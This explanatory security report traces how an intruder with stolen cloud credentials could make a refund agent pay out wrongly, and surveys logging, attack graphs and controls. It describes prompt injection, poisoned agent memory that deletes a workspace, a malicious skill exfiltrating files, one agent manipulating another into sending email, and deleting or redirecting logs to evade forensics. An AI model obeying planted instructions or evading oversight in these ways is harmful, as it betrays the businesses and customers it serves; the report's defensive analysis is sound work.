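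Jurgen Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, describes similar results in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* (April 2026). In several authorised tests, his colleagues tricked people into giving them access, then used the company's approved AI to carry out the rest of the attack, including stealing data and changing policies. In some environments, an attacker could also change the labels that mark data as sensitive. A filter that relies on those labels would let a relabelled file leave the company without raising an alarm.

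The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an attacker who hijacked a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant at a software provider. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned and helped install it. The attacker used the developer's session to steal GitHub tokens and spread a worm to about 100 internal repositories. The developer was authorized to use that session, so checking who was signed in would not have revealed the attack.

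TrendAI's return-to-tool attacks, in which planted text makes an agent misuse its tools, may not produce unusual sign-ins or network connections. TrendAI goes further and claims that they generate "no anomalous signals", but its own advice contradicts this. It tells defenders to learn which tools each agent normally calls, in what order and how often, and treats a departure from this pattern after the agent reads outside content as a strong sign of an attack. An agent that suddenly copies authentication tokens into a public comment would probably depart from its pattern.

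The refund agent's actions would not look unusual, because it searches the policy, looks up the order and requests a refund, just as it does for an honest customer. A high volume of requests might reveal the attacker, but the attacker can keep the volume low, for example by claiming two refunds a day. That would not produce a spike like the one Help Net Security also describes, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved, made over 15,000 calls in less than an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

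### Edits without a release and requests without a customer

When software starts behaving strangely, developers usually check their latest release first. An edit to a shared prompt won't appear there because it doesn't trigger a redeployment, as XM Cyber notes in The Hacker News.

CloudTrail records such an edit by default because updating a prompt is a management operation, but the developers may never look there if another team is responsible for the cloud logs. The rewritten refund policy is harder to find. Editing a document is one of the simplest ways to change what the agent does and one of the least likely to leave a record, because CloudTrail records that a file was overwritten only if the shop has enabled data events for that bucket.

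Finding out which person an agent was acting for can be just as hard. The model request log automatically identifies the caller by role and session name. At the shop, that role is the agent's, no matter which customer it is serving.

The log has one field that callers can fill in, a set of optional labels. With little effort, the shop could have the agent's program put the customer's session number there and have the refund function write the same number in its own log. An investigator could then match each refund to its prompt. However, Bedrock records whatever labels the caller supplies, so an intruder running code on the agent's machine could enter another customer's number. The labels would help to trace a refund caused by a doctored policy, but they would be poor evidence against someone who had taken over the agent's identity.

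### Missing inventories and divided teams

A security team also has to know that an agent exists. In client assessments over the previous year, Mandiant generally found no registers of AI applications and the systems they depend on. Lists of the components in AI software were missing or out of date, or nobody required developers to keep them. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) adds that some business units deployed AI tools without review, and security teams often had limited power to stop them.

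To be useful, the shop's inventory of agents has to include the documents, roles and functions that each agent depends on. Suppose the security team gets an alert that someone has overwritten a file in a storage bucket. This happens constantly, so nobody will investigate unless the team knows that an agent uses this file to decide who gets a refund.

The records are often divided among teams too. At the shop, the cloud team might have the CloudTrail logs, while the developers have the prompts and traces and the accountants have the payment records, so each group would see only its own part of the altered refund. Mandiant advises security teams to ask developers for data on the order in which agents call tools and on sudden changes in the ratio of input to output tokens. Teams that have to ask for this data evidently don't receive it routinely. One possible cause, Kutscher suggests, is that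 security chiefs are not always involved when companies deploy AI.

Some security teams look for the wrong threats. Mandiant describes a company whose leaders told their security staff to prevent model theft and training data poisoning. The application called another company's model over the internet, so the company had no model to steal or training data to poison. In another case, the actual weakness was that developers had stored chatbot conversations in the browser history.

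Mandiant, which sells fixes for the problems it reports, drew its findings from companies that hired it for an assessment, and it does not say how many of them had each problem. Those companies may be more careful than average, or they may have already suspected that something was wrong.

TrendAI's claim that "most security teams" cannot yet see the path from cloud to agent is about how common the problem is, so it needs a survey. The figures TrendAI cites measure other things:

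- 47% of organisations lack full visibility of their cloud assets when they use several clouds.
- 63% of the organisations affected by breaches in an IBM study had no AI governance policy or were still writing one.
- 86% of employees use AI tools for work every week, and 34% use free versions of tools their company has approved, according to the security company BlackFog.
- 47% of people who use generative AI do so through personal accounts, according to the security company Netskope.

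TrendAI does not give the sample or the question behind any of these figures. An employee pasting a contract into a personal chatbot account is a real risk, but it has little to do with an intruder editing a production agent's policy. The first figure is the most relevant, but it concerns cloud assets in general and, taken literally, falls just short of "most".

None of these figures measures whether a security team can list its agents or trace an agent's action back to the change that caused it. TrendAI may well be right that most teams have this problem, given the logging defaults and what Mandiant found at its clients. But TrendAI's evidence does not establish this, and the company sells products meant to solve the problem.

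### Redirecting and deleting the logs

An intruder can also interfere with the records. The intruder in the Sysdig case didn't need to, because they had confirmed that the victim kept no log of model calls. XM Cyber lists three things an intruder could do if a log exists. An intruder with permission to read the storage bucket could collect the sensitive data in old prompts. One with permission to change the logging settings could redirect future entries to a bucket they control. One with permission to delete files or log streams could remove evidence of what they had asked the model to do. XM Cyber's article reports no real case of any of these.

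AWS makes the second attack harder by accepting only log destinations in the same account and region as the logging configuration. The intruder therefore could not send the log directly to a bucket in their own AWS account. They would need a bucket in the victim's account that they could also read, which may require further permissions and leave more traces.

If the log were deleted, the shop would lose the text of the conversations, which is the most informative part of the forensic trail and which AWS cannot recover from CloudTrail. CloudTrail would still show which identity called which model, and when, so XM Cyber's claim that deleting the log eliminates "the forensic trail entirely" is too strong.

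An intruder who changes the logging settings is easier to detect than one who deletes old log files. Changing the settings is a management operation, which CloudTrail records by default, and ready-made alerts exist for it. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Security* includes alerts for a deleted logging configuration and a deleted guardrail. A rule in Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* rates any change to the settings as highly severe and is labelled as producing little noise, which makes sense because companies rarely have a reason to change them. Deleting old log files from a bucket is a data event, so CloudTrail doesn't record it by default.

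Attackers have deleted logs in a real campaign against GitHub accounts. In Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026), Wiz describes a tool that uses stolen tokens to plant an automated job in every repository they can open. The job prints the repository's secrets to its log, in an encoding that GitHub's masking does not recognise. The tool downloads the log and deletes the run seconds later. Everything passes through GitHub's interface, so no connection to an attacker's server appears on the victim's network. By October 2026, Wiz had recovered more than 13,500 planted branches (separate lines of work in a repository) from over 850 compromised accounts.

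Since 28 July, GitHub has held suspicious jobs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, but this does not cover private repositories. In private repositories, GitHub's audit log still recorded that the runs had finished and that the tool had deleted them. CloudTrail recorded the victims' own automated jobs assuming AWS roles from the attacker's branches. The attacker had deleted only the record within reach, so a company that kept no GitHub logs could still find the intrusion by searching CloudTrail for the branch names.

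### What ordinary logs already reveal

Most of these paths begin with steps that cloud logs have recorded for years. AWS's *Incident response guide for AWS CloudTrail investigations* works through one example with log entries from 22 September 2025. AWS calls the example a scenario, but it appears to be based on a real intrusion, because the guide refers to a customer's answers during the investigation.

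The intruder used a flaw in a web application to obtain a machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service. The log then shows four events:

1. At 15:53:49, the web application's role tried to create a user called "adm1n", with the number 1 in place of the letter i. AWS refused.
2. At 15:59:29, someone used the role to sign in to the AWS web console without a second sign-in step.
3. At 17:20:00, the role requested a list of Bedrock models in a different region.
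4. At 17:25:48, it called one of them, sending 944 tokens and receiving 126.

The same role appears in all four entries, and its session name identifies the machine whose credentials were stolen. Another field shows that the credentials came from the older version of the metadata service, which gives them to anyone who can make the machine send a simple request. An investigator can therefore reconstruct the path from the web application to the model without special AI monitoring. The intruder's requests to the model are lost unless the customer had turned on the model request log.

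A web application has no legitimate reason to create users, so the first event should have triggered an alert. Anyone who responded immediately would have had 92 minutes before the intruder called a model. AWS also offers GuardDuty, an optional service that analyses CloudTrail logs for suspicious behaviour, such as a user signing in from a new location and removing guardrails.

One of the guide's tests may work less well for agents. The test checks a field that CloudTrail fills in only when an AWS service makes a request on the customer's behalf. An empty field means the caller acted directly, which may point to a thief with stolen credentials. But an agent whose own program calls AWS directly also leaves the field empty, so its normal requests would look the same as a thief's.

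CloudTrail has also missed some errors. In tests described in Sysdig's *Bedrock Slip*, some model calls with invalid settings returned an error to the caller, but CloudTrail showed no sign of it. The tests were done no later than mid-2025, and AWS may have changed this since.

Ordinary logs work best on the early steps, when an intruder tests what they can access and takes on new roles. They become less useful as the intruder gets closer to the agent, because the remaining steps look more like normal work. The shop's best chance to catch the attack may have come days before anyone falsified the policy, when a developer's key was used from an unfamiliar network address.

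### Linking an agent's reasoning to its actions

Even a complete record of an agent's calls may not show why it made them. An agent that deletes a file may be following instructions from its user or from a poisoned document, and the system log looks the same in both cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, call this a semantic gap. To close it, they propose Agent-BOM, named after the bills of materials that list a program's components.

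Agent-BOM represents a system as a graph, B = (A, V, E, α). A is the set of agents. V is the set of nodes. Some nodes are lasting parts of the system, such as prompts, tools and memories, and others are temporary states of a single run, such as a goal, a decision or an action. E is the set of arrows between nodes, for example from a piece of context to the memory it came from. The function α attaches security information to nodes and arrows, such as where a text came from, whether anyone has tampered with it and whether the user confirmed an action.

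An audit starts at a suspicious node and follows the graph back to an origin and forward to the effects. It then checks the path against a rule. For poisoned memory, the rule requires that the stored text came from an untrusted or invalid source and influenced a later decision or action.

The researchers built a plugin that constructs this graph for OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model. The existing logs were not enough. They had to add recording code to OpenClaw to capture how it assembled each prompt and how the model's output affected later steps. They then staged four attacks based on earlier reports:

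- A deletion command disguised as a maintenance rule entered the agent's memory, and in a later session the agent deleted its own workspace.
- A skill that claimed to look up the weather read sensitive local files and sent them out.
- A tampered message gave one of three cooperating agents the wrong role, and the error spread to another.
- An agent with a malicious system prompt persuaded a second agent to store a false preference, after which the second agent sent an email without asking its user.

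The graph connected the cause to the effect in all four laboratory cases. This is a useful demonstration but an easy test, because Li and colleagues knew what had happened in each case and had written rules for the same ten OWASP risks that the attacks represent. They give no rate of missed attacks or false alarms, so the study doesn't show how the method would perform with one attack among a thousand ordinary sessions. They acknowledge that missing records can leave a path incomplete or a verdict uncertain.

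The study also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model service, the operating system, the containers or the recording system. This assumption excludes much of what an intruder in a cloud account might do. For example, someone who can replace the agent's code could also remove the code that records its reasoning.

Agent-BOM would have difficulty detecting the false refund policy even with perfect records. An auditor could use its graph to trace the €180 payment back to the passage that justified it, which isn't possible with the shop's separate logs. But the rules check for an untrusted or invalid source, and this passage comes from the shop's own bucket under its usual name. The audit would flag the passage only if an earlier check had compared the text with an approved copy and marked it as altered.

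## How to map the paths and where to break them

The graph that Li and colleagues built helps an investigator reconstruct what an agent did. A company can also draw a graph before an attack, to find the routes an intruder could take and decide which to close. Cloud security tools have mapped these routes for ordinary accounts for years. Graphs that include agents are newer, and there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

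### How an attack graph works

An attack graph consists of nodes joined by arrows, called edges. Each node is an identity or a component, such as a developer's key, a role, the refund policy or the refund function. An edge from one node to another means an attacker who controls the first can take over or change the second. An attack path is a chain of edges. Removing any edge in the chain breaks that path, but the attacker may have other paths.

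Tools for AWS derive most edges from permissions. According to a conference description, the free tool *Principal Mapper (PMapper)* represents an account's users and roles as nodes and draws an edge wherever one can act as another. In an example from Unit 42's *IAM-Deescalate*, user A can take on role B. Role B can create an access key for user C, change C's password, or start a machine that runs under role D. C and D are administrators, so a thief with A's key is two steps from controlling the account, even if A's own permissions look harmless.

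Unit 42's tool looks for edges that lead from ordinary identities to administrators. In this case it would add a policy that denies role B those three operations. A could still use B, but this path would end at B. In a test on 31 known ways to gain administrator rights, the tool closed the 24 that PMapper had recognised. The other seven stayed open because the tool can't remove an edge that is missing from the graph.

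The list of known techniques has since grown. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) describes 65, including 27 missed by every open-source tool the company checked. In one that PMapper misses, the attacker creates an AgentCore code interpreter under a more powerful role and runs code in it.

A permission creates an edge only under certain conditions. Datadog Security Labs explains that someone who can replace a Lambda function's code gains no new permissions unless the function runs under a useful role and something calls it. At the invented shop, the agent calls the refund function for every refund, so an intruder who has replaced the code only has to wait for the next one. The intruder wants the payment key that the function holds, so a tool that searches only for routes to administrator rights would ignore this edge. It would also ignore a role's permission to overwrite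 the refund policy, because the policy is a file, not an identity. To find these paths, the shop has to make the wrongful refund the end point of its graph.

### Adding agents to the graph

Commercial tools have started to include agents. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) announced extensions of its graph product, BloodHound Enterprise, for AWS and Microsoft's agent identity system. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) lists the kinds of path the Microsoft extension is meant to expose. For example, a public agent may let anonymous visitors use the access of a signed-in identity, and an attacker who compromises one identity template may gain the identities of several agents. Both sources are product announcements, so they show what the tools are meant to do but not how many paths they find.

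*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), from Ben-Gurion University, extends MulVAL, an older attack-graph program, to applications made of several agents. An analyst first lists facts about the application, such as which agent receives users' messages, which model each agent runs on, how agents pass messages to one another and which guardrails are missing. Rules then combine these facts into attack steps. One rule treats an agent as open to prompt injection if it receives users' input, its model is known to be vulnerable to prompt injection and nothing cleans the input. A second agent that takes the first one's output and can browse the internet may then become the attacker's next step.

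Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on a trip planner and an email responder, both running on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model since superseded. In the trip planner, a doctored request sent one agent to a malicious website. Hidden text on the site then led another agent to put a dangerous location in the traveller's itinerary. ATAG drew this path correctly, but the researchers had written rules for this scenario, so the result doesn't show that ATAG would find an attack nobody anticipated.

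The rules for both applications also start from a message to an agent. To map the shop's paths, someone would have to add rules for stolen credentials, edited prompts and overwritten documents. MulVAL's existing rules may not help much. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) found that these rules covered less than a quarter of the techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack methods, and concluded that MulVAL was not yet reliable for assessing risk.

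A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, but the tools' code determines what they can do. *ACaM* (November 2026) therefore proposes mapping an agent's real capabilities before deployment, including dangerous ones that no description mentions. *AgentLens* (November 2026) marks known weaknesses on an agent's components and treats guardrails as conditions that can block a path. In its example, a setting in the coding assistant Aider turns off the check on one model's output, so a second model can act on that output unchecked. A graph drawn as if the check were always on would omit this path.

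### From one stolen key to a wrongful refund

Suppose an intruder has stolen a developer's key at the shop. The key leads to a role with three edit rights, each of which opens a route to a wrongful refund. The probabilities below are invented. The first column is the chance that the intruder makes the change and gets it into use, and the second is the chance that this then leads to a wrongful refund.

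| Route | Change succeeds | Refund follows | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the system prompt | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Replace the refund function | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Falsify the refund policy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Few people at the shop can update the refund function, so the first number in that row is low, but a replaced function pays out every time it runs. The policy is easy to overwrite, but the shop's help page still states the old rule, and in this example the model usually detects the conflict and refuses.

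If the three routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.86, or about 0.42, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.58. If the shop removes the rights to edit the prompt and the function, only the policy route remains and the risk falls to 0.14. Removing just one of those two rights lowers the risk to 0.40, and removing only the right to edit the policy lowers it to 0.51. With these numbers, preventing the policy edit reduces the risk least, even though it is the edit the intruder is most likely to manage.

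The assumption of independence is doubtful, because all three routes start from the same key and all fail if the developer cancels that key in time. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the key still works, that anyone with a working key can overwrite the policy, and that the routes are otherwise independent. Each route's overall probability stays as shown in the table, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 0.58 to 0.52. Without any assumption about how the routes are related, that chance could be from 0.30, if the weaker routes succeed only when the strongest does, to 0.74, if no two succeed together. The 0.14 does not change, because only one route is left by then.

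ATAG also multiplies success rates along a path, using rates that other researchers have published for attacks on particular models. But where several routes reach the same goal, it keeps only the highest score, so it would rate this example at 0.30. That is enough to rank the routes, but it understates the shop's total risk if the intruder can try more than one.

Errors in the estimates can matter more than the choice of formula. The 0.2 for the falsified policy depends on the help page contradicting it. An intruder who edits both pages might raise this to 0.6, which would make the policy the most dangerous route, at 0.42. Removing the other two rights would then leave three times as much risk as first calculated. The shop could check the estimate by giving a copy of its agent a false policy and counting how often it pays.

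### Controls and the edges they remove

The table lists the main controls by the edge each one removes from the shop's graph.

| Control | Edge it removes | What an intruder may still do |
|---|---|---|
| An identity for each agent, with only the permissions it needs | From one agent to other agents, their memories and unrelated data | Request any refund the agent itself may request |
| Separate identities for editing the agent and for running it | From the running agent to its own prompt, code and rules | Steal an editor's credentials |
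| Reviewed and signed versions | From an unapproved edit to the version customers use | Get a bad change approved, or take over the system that signs |
| Restricted writes to documents and memory | From other roles to the refund policy and stored records | Take over the one role that may write, or get the agent to save a false statement |
| Short-lived tokens | From an old stolen credential to everything it could reach | Act before the token expires, or fetch a new one from the machine |

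The best edges to remove are those that several routes share. All three routes in the example start with the stolen key. If the shop had issued a token that expired after an hour instead, a copy that leaked last month would be useless for any of them. The routes also meet at the payment company, where a cap on refunds would limit the loss whichever route the intruder had used. By contrast, a signature on the system prompt protects against only the first route.

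For signing to work, the program that loads a prompt or policy must check the signature every time and refuse any version that fails. The role that can edit the prompt or policy must also have no access to the signing key, because otherwise an intruder with that role can sign a false policy.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes eight months of access control in production for more than 20 agents that help run a cloud provider's network. All six authors work at Microsoft. Each agent acts for a particular employee and can do only what that employee's permissions, the agent's own role and the current task all allow. It cannot change core systems or network devices itself, so it hands any change it proposes to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have reviewed and tested. Playbooks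 can hold limited permission to make changes, and raised permissions last at most eight hours.

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes in that time and 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges, all of which the system blocked. The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations and took an average of 3.2 milliseconds to check a request. The absence of unauthorised changes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count would not include an attempt that nobody detected. Some of the refusals involved no attacker, since the agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope when their models hallucinated abilities the agents did not have.

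The design also leaves some edges in place. The agents could write to telemetry and corporate development systems, subject to each tool's rules, so a graph of this network would have to include any route from those systems back to production. The permission rules are files in a code repository. Reviewers must approve each change, which then takes effect within 30 seconds. An intruder who could approve changes would quickly gain any access the new rule allowed.

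Removing an edge can also break something that depends on it. In *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, Shaikh (2026), who works at the monitoring company Dynatrace, tested this on an artificial hospital system of 36 services. Shaikh asked language models to repair security weaknesses and counted a repair as correct only if it removed the weakness and kept the services working. For weaknesses whose repair depended on how the live system was set up, the models were right 11.1% of the time when they saw only the scanner's report, and 78.0% when they also saw which services called one another and what data each used.

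These were automated repairs in a laboratory, and an engineer who knew the system might do better than the models did without the map. But the same problem arises when someone tightens an agent's permissions. If the shop's monthly accounting job reads the refund policy under the role that is about to lose access, nobody may notice the failure until the end of the month. The shop needs a record of which permissions each program uses, over a period long enough to include its rare tasks.

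### Checking each action outside the agent

Some controls act when the agent requests an action, so they can help even after an intruder has changed a document or a prompt. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that watches an agent during a trial period, learns which tools it normally calls, in what order and with what inputs, and then blocks calls that don't fit. This saves people from writing the rules by hand, but it assumes that nobody misleads the agent during the trial. The checks also run inside the agent's own program, so an intruder who replaces that program can remove them.

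KedgeFlow, a design from October 2026, puts the check in separate systems. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, divide the work between an agent that can only propose actions, a controller that approves them and a gateway that carries them out. A €45 refund would go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a refund of €45 on a particular order.
2. The controller checks the proposal against its policy and against evidence from other systems, such as the warehouse's record of returned parcels. If the proposal passes, the controller issues a signed grant for this refund only.
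3. The agent presents the grant to the gateway. The gateway checks that the request matches it exactly and marks it as used, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed.
4. The gateway obtains a credential for the payment system, confirms that the approval is still current and sends the request. The agent never holds this credential.
5. The gateway records the result. If the reply gets lost, it marks the outcome as unknown and does not allow the agent to try again with the same grant.

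A grant permits only one refund of one amount, unlike the shop's €200 rule. An intruder who stole the agent's identity could not use it to pay anyone directly, and a malicious model gateway that inserted a second refund would have to get it past the controller.

He and Yu tested a prototype on one computer with a mock target. A script simulated a compromised agent, so the tests don't measure how often an attacker could mislead a real model. In one test, simultaneous requests tried to use 82 grants a total of 6,560 times, and each grant worked exactly once. The researchers then staged 12 attacks. The system refused forged approvals, altered targets and altered parameters before they had any effect. When 32 identical requests arrived together, it carried out only one. In another case, the target made the change but its reply was lost, and the system refused the second request.

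One staged attack succeeded. The researchers gave the controller a deliberately permissive policy, and it approved a harmful action that the gateway then carried out correctly. He and Yu state that the guarantees fail if an attacker compromises the people or systems that set policy or issue grants. The shop would therefore have to keep the controller in a different account from the agent, with different administrators.

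The gateway protects the payment system only if someone finds and closes every direct route to it, including old credentials and remote sessions. KedgeFlow also doesn't detect when two grants serve the same purpose, so the controller's policy still has to add up the refunds on each order.

The prototype used scripts in place of a working controller, and the paper does not establish how well the design would work with real payment systems or several gateways in different places. The tests are good evidence that the gateway can enforce a decision, but whoever writes the policy still has the harder problem of deciding which refunds are legitimate.

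### Proving which software is running

Attestation lets a customer detect attacks that replace software. The processor calculates a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the loaded program and signs it with a key built into the hardware. Before sending any data, the customer compares this measurement with that of the approved program. If an intruder has changed the program, the measurements differ.

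*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so even a compromised cloud operator cannot read it. The model runs on a graphics processor with similar protection. Omega measures the agent's code, its model, any added model weights and the rules for its tools, and reports the results to the user. It also checks each tool call against those rules outside the agent's own process and keeps a tamper-evident log.

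Measurement took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. To avoid repeating this for every request, Omega keeps the results and adds only what is new, which takes about 0.2 seconds. In a test with web tasks, each turn of an agent's work took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, excluding measurement time. The prototype lacked trusted start-up and the hardware layer that separates agents from the software controlling them. Bodea and colleagues estimate that this layer would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but they have not demonstrated the complete system.

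AEGIS, the sealed gateway that Xie and colleagues designed, uses attestation only to protect traffic between an agent and its model provider. The relay inside it has 851 lines of code, so a person could realistically read all of it. The prototype blocked all four kinds of malicious-gateway attack that the researchers tried, including altering tool calls and stealing credentials.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without the sealed hardware added 3.7, so the protection accounted for about 2 milliseconds. Large requests had longer delays, with 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Since a call to a model takes about a second, few users would notice the delay on ordinary text.

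Both designs rely on the hardware, which has known weaknesses. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can extract data from sealed hardware through physical access or through side channels, which are traces, such as timing, that a computation leaves behind. Both studies exclude these attacks. This matters most to a customer who distrusts the cloud provider, because the provider's staff can reach the machines, while an intruder with a developer's stolen key usually cannot. AEGIS also reveals the size and timing of the encrypted messages, and an observer may be able to reconstruct parts of a model's reply from these alone.

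Attestation shows which software is running, not whether it is safe. If an intruder gets malicious code through the shop's normal release process, the shop will record the new measurement as approved. In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the company's own pipeline signed the malicious version, which would have passed such a check.

Attestation also doesn't ensure that an agent's information is true. Suppose the shop's refund agent runs on Omega with the approved code, model and prompt. If an intruder overwrites the refund policy, the agent retrieves the new text and sends the payment, even though all the software measurements are correct. AEGIS has a similar limit, because it assumes the provider and the model are honest, and it delivers whatever they send unchanged.

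### What the standard frameworks cover

Companies often check their defences against published frameworks, and the main ones cover different parts of the path. MITRE's ATT&CK is strongest on the early steps, in which an intruder steals credentials and gains wider access. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, covers later steps. Gandhi and colleagues use it to classify attacks such as stealing data by poisoning the documents an agent retrieves. They note that ATLAS doesn't list which model versions an attack works on or how to carry it out, so a company can't derive probabilities from it.

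The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for applications built on language models concentrates on what happens at the agent. Malik and colleagues match four of its ten risks to controls in their system. They counter prompt injection by cleaning inputs and checking tool parameters, disclosure of sensitive information by filtering outputs, and unlimited resource use by capping the number of operations. The remaining risk, excessive agency, is that an agent can do more than its task requires. It most closely matches the overly broad roles on Google's and Amazon's platforms, and the remedy is to deny any action not expressly allowed.

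The US standards agency NIST published its zero-trust architecture in 2020, before agents of this kind existed. Under this architecture, a system should check every request and never trust one because of where it comes from, which is the opposite of inherited trust. The architecture also separates the component that decides on access from the one that enforces the decision. He and Yu cite it as a precedent for KedgeFlow. In the shop, it would require a check each time the agent's role called the refund function. A refund based on the falsified policy could still get through, because the request would come from the right identity and be for a permitted amount.

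The shop can learn from a framework that it should protect the documents its agent reads, but it has to draw its own graph to find out that a developer's test key leads to the role that can overwrite one of them.

### What human approval costs

Having a person review every refund before it is paid would break all three routes at a late stage, if the reviewer could check the claim against something the intruder had not changed. A reviewer who consulted the falsified policy would approve the refund just as the agent did. Reviewers would also have to approve payments at the payment company or in another separate system, because a replaced refund function could ignore their decision or pay a different amount.

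Reviewing every refund takes a lot of staff time. If the shop handles 300 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, that is ten hours of work a day, more than one full-time job. The shop could review only refunds above €100, but an intruder who knew the threshold would keep each request below it.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) cites research showing that overloaded reviewers start approving requests without reading them or stop reviewing altogether. Agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, far more than anyone can follow. The paper also cites attacks that forge the approval request, so that the reviewer sees one action and the agent carries out another. The approval screen therefore has to get the order number and amount from the system that will make the payment.

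The specification that Errico proposes should require human review less often. It blocks some actions outright and decides on others by comparing them with what the user asked for. If the information is unclear or contradictory, it suspends the action until someone can look into it. However, the comparison with the user's request would not catch an accomplice who asks for a refund and receives one.

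Approving changes to the agent takes much less work than approving its actions. The shop might edit its refund policy twice a month and its refund function twice a year. A second employee could compare each new version with the old one in a few minutes, and would probably question a sentence that promised refunds without a return. The storage system has to enforce this approval, because otherwise an intruder can write to the bucket directly. The approver also needs a separate login, so that an intruder can't use one stolen key to both make a change and approve it.

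Even this causes delays. At Microsoft, a typical change to the agents' permission rules took 5.3 days when a central team handled it and 0.8 days after each tool's own team took over. Malik and colleagues warn, however, that such teams may lack the expertise to write safe rules. A shop that discovers a false refund policy can't wait most of a day for approval to correct it, so it also needs a quick way to restore the last approved version.
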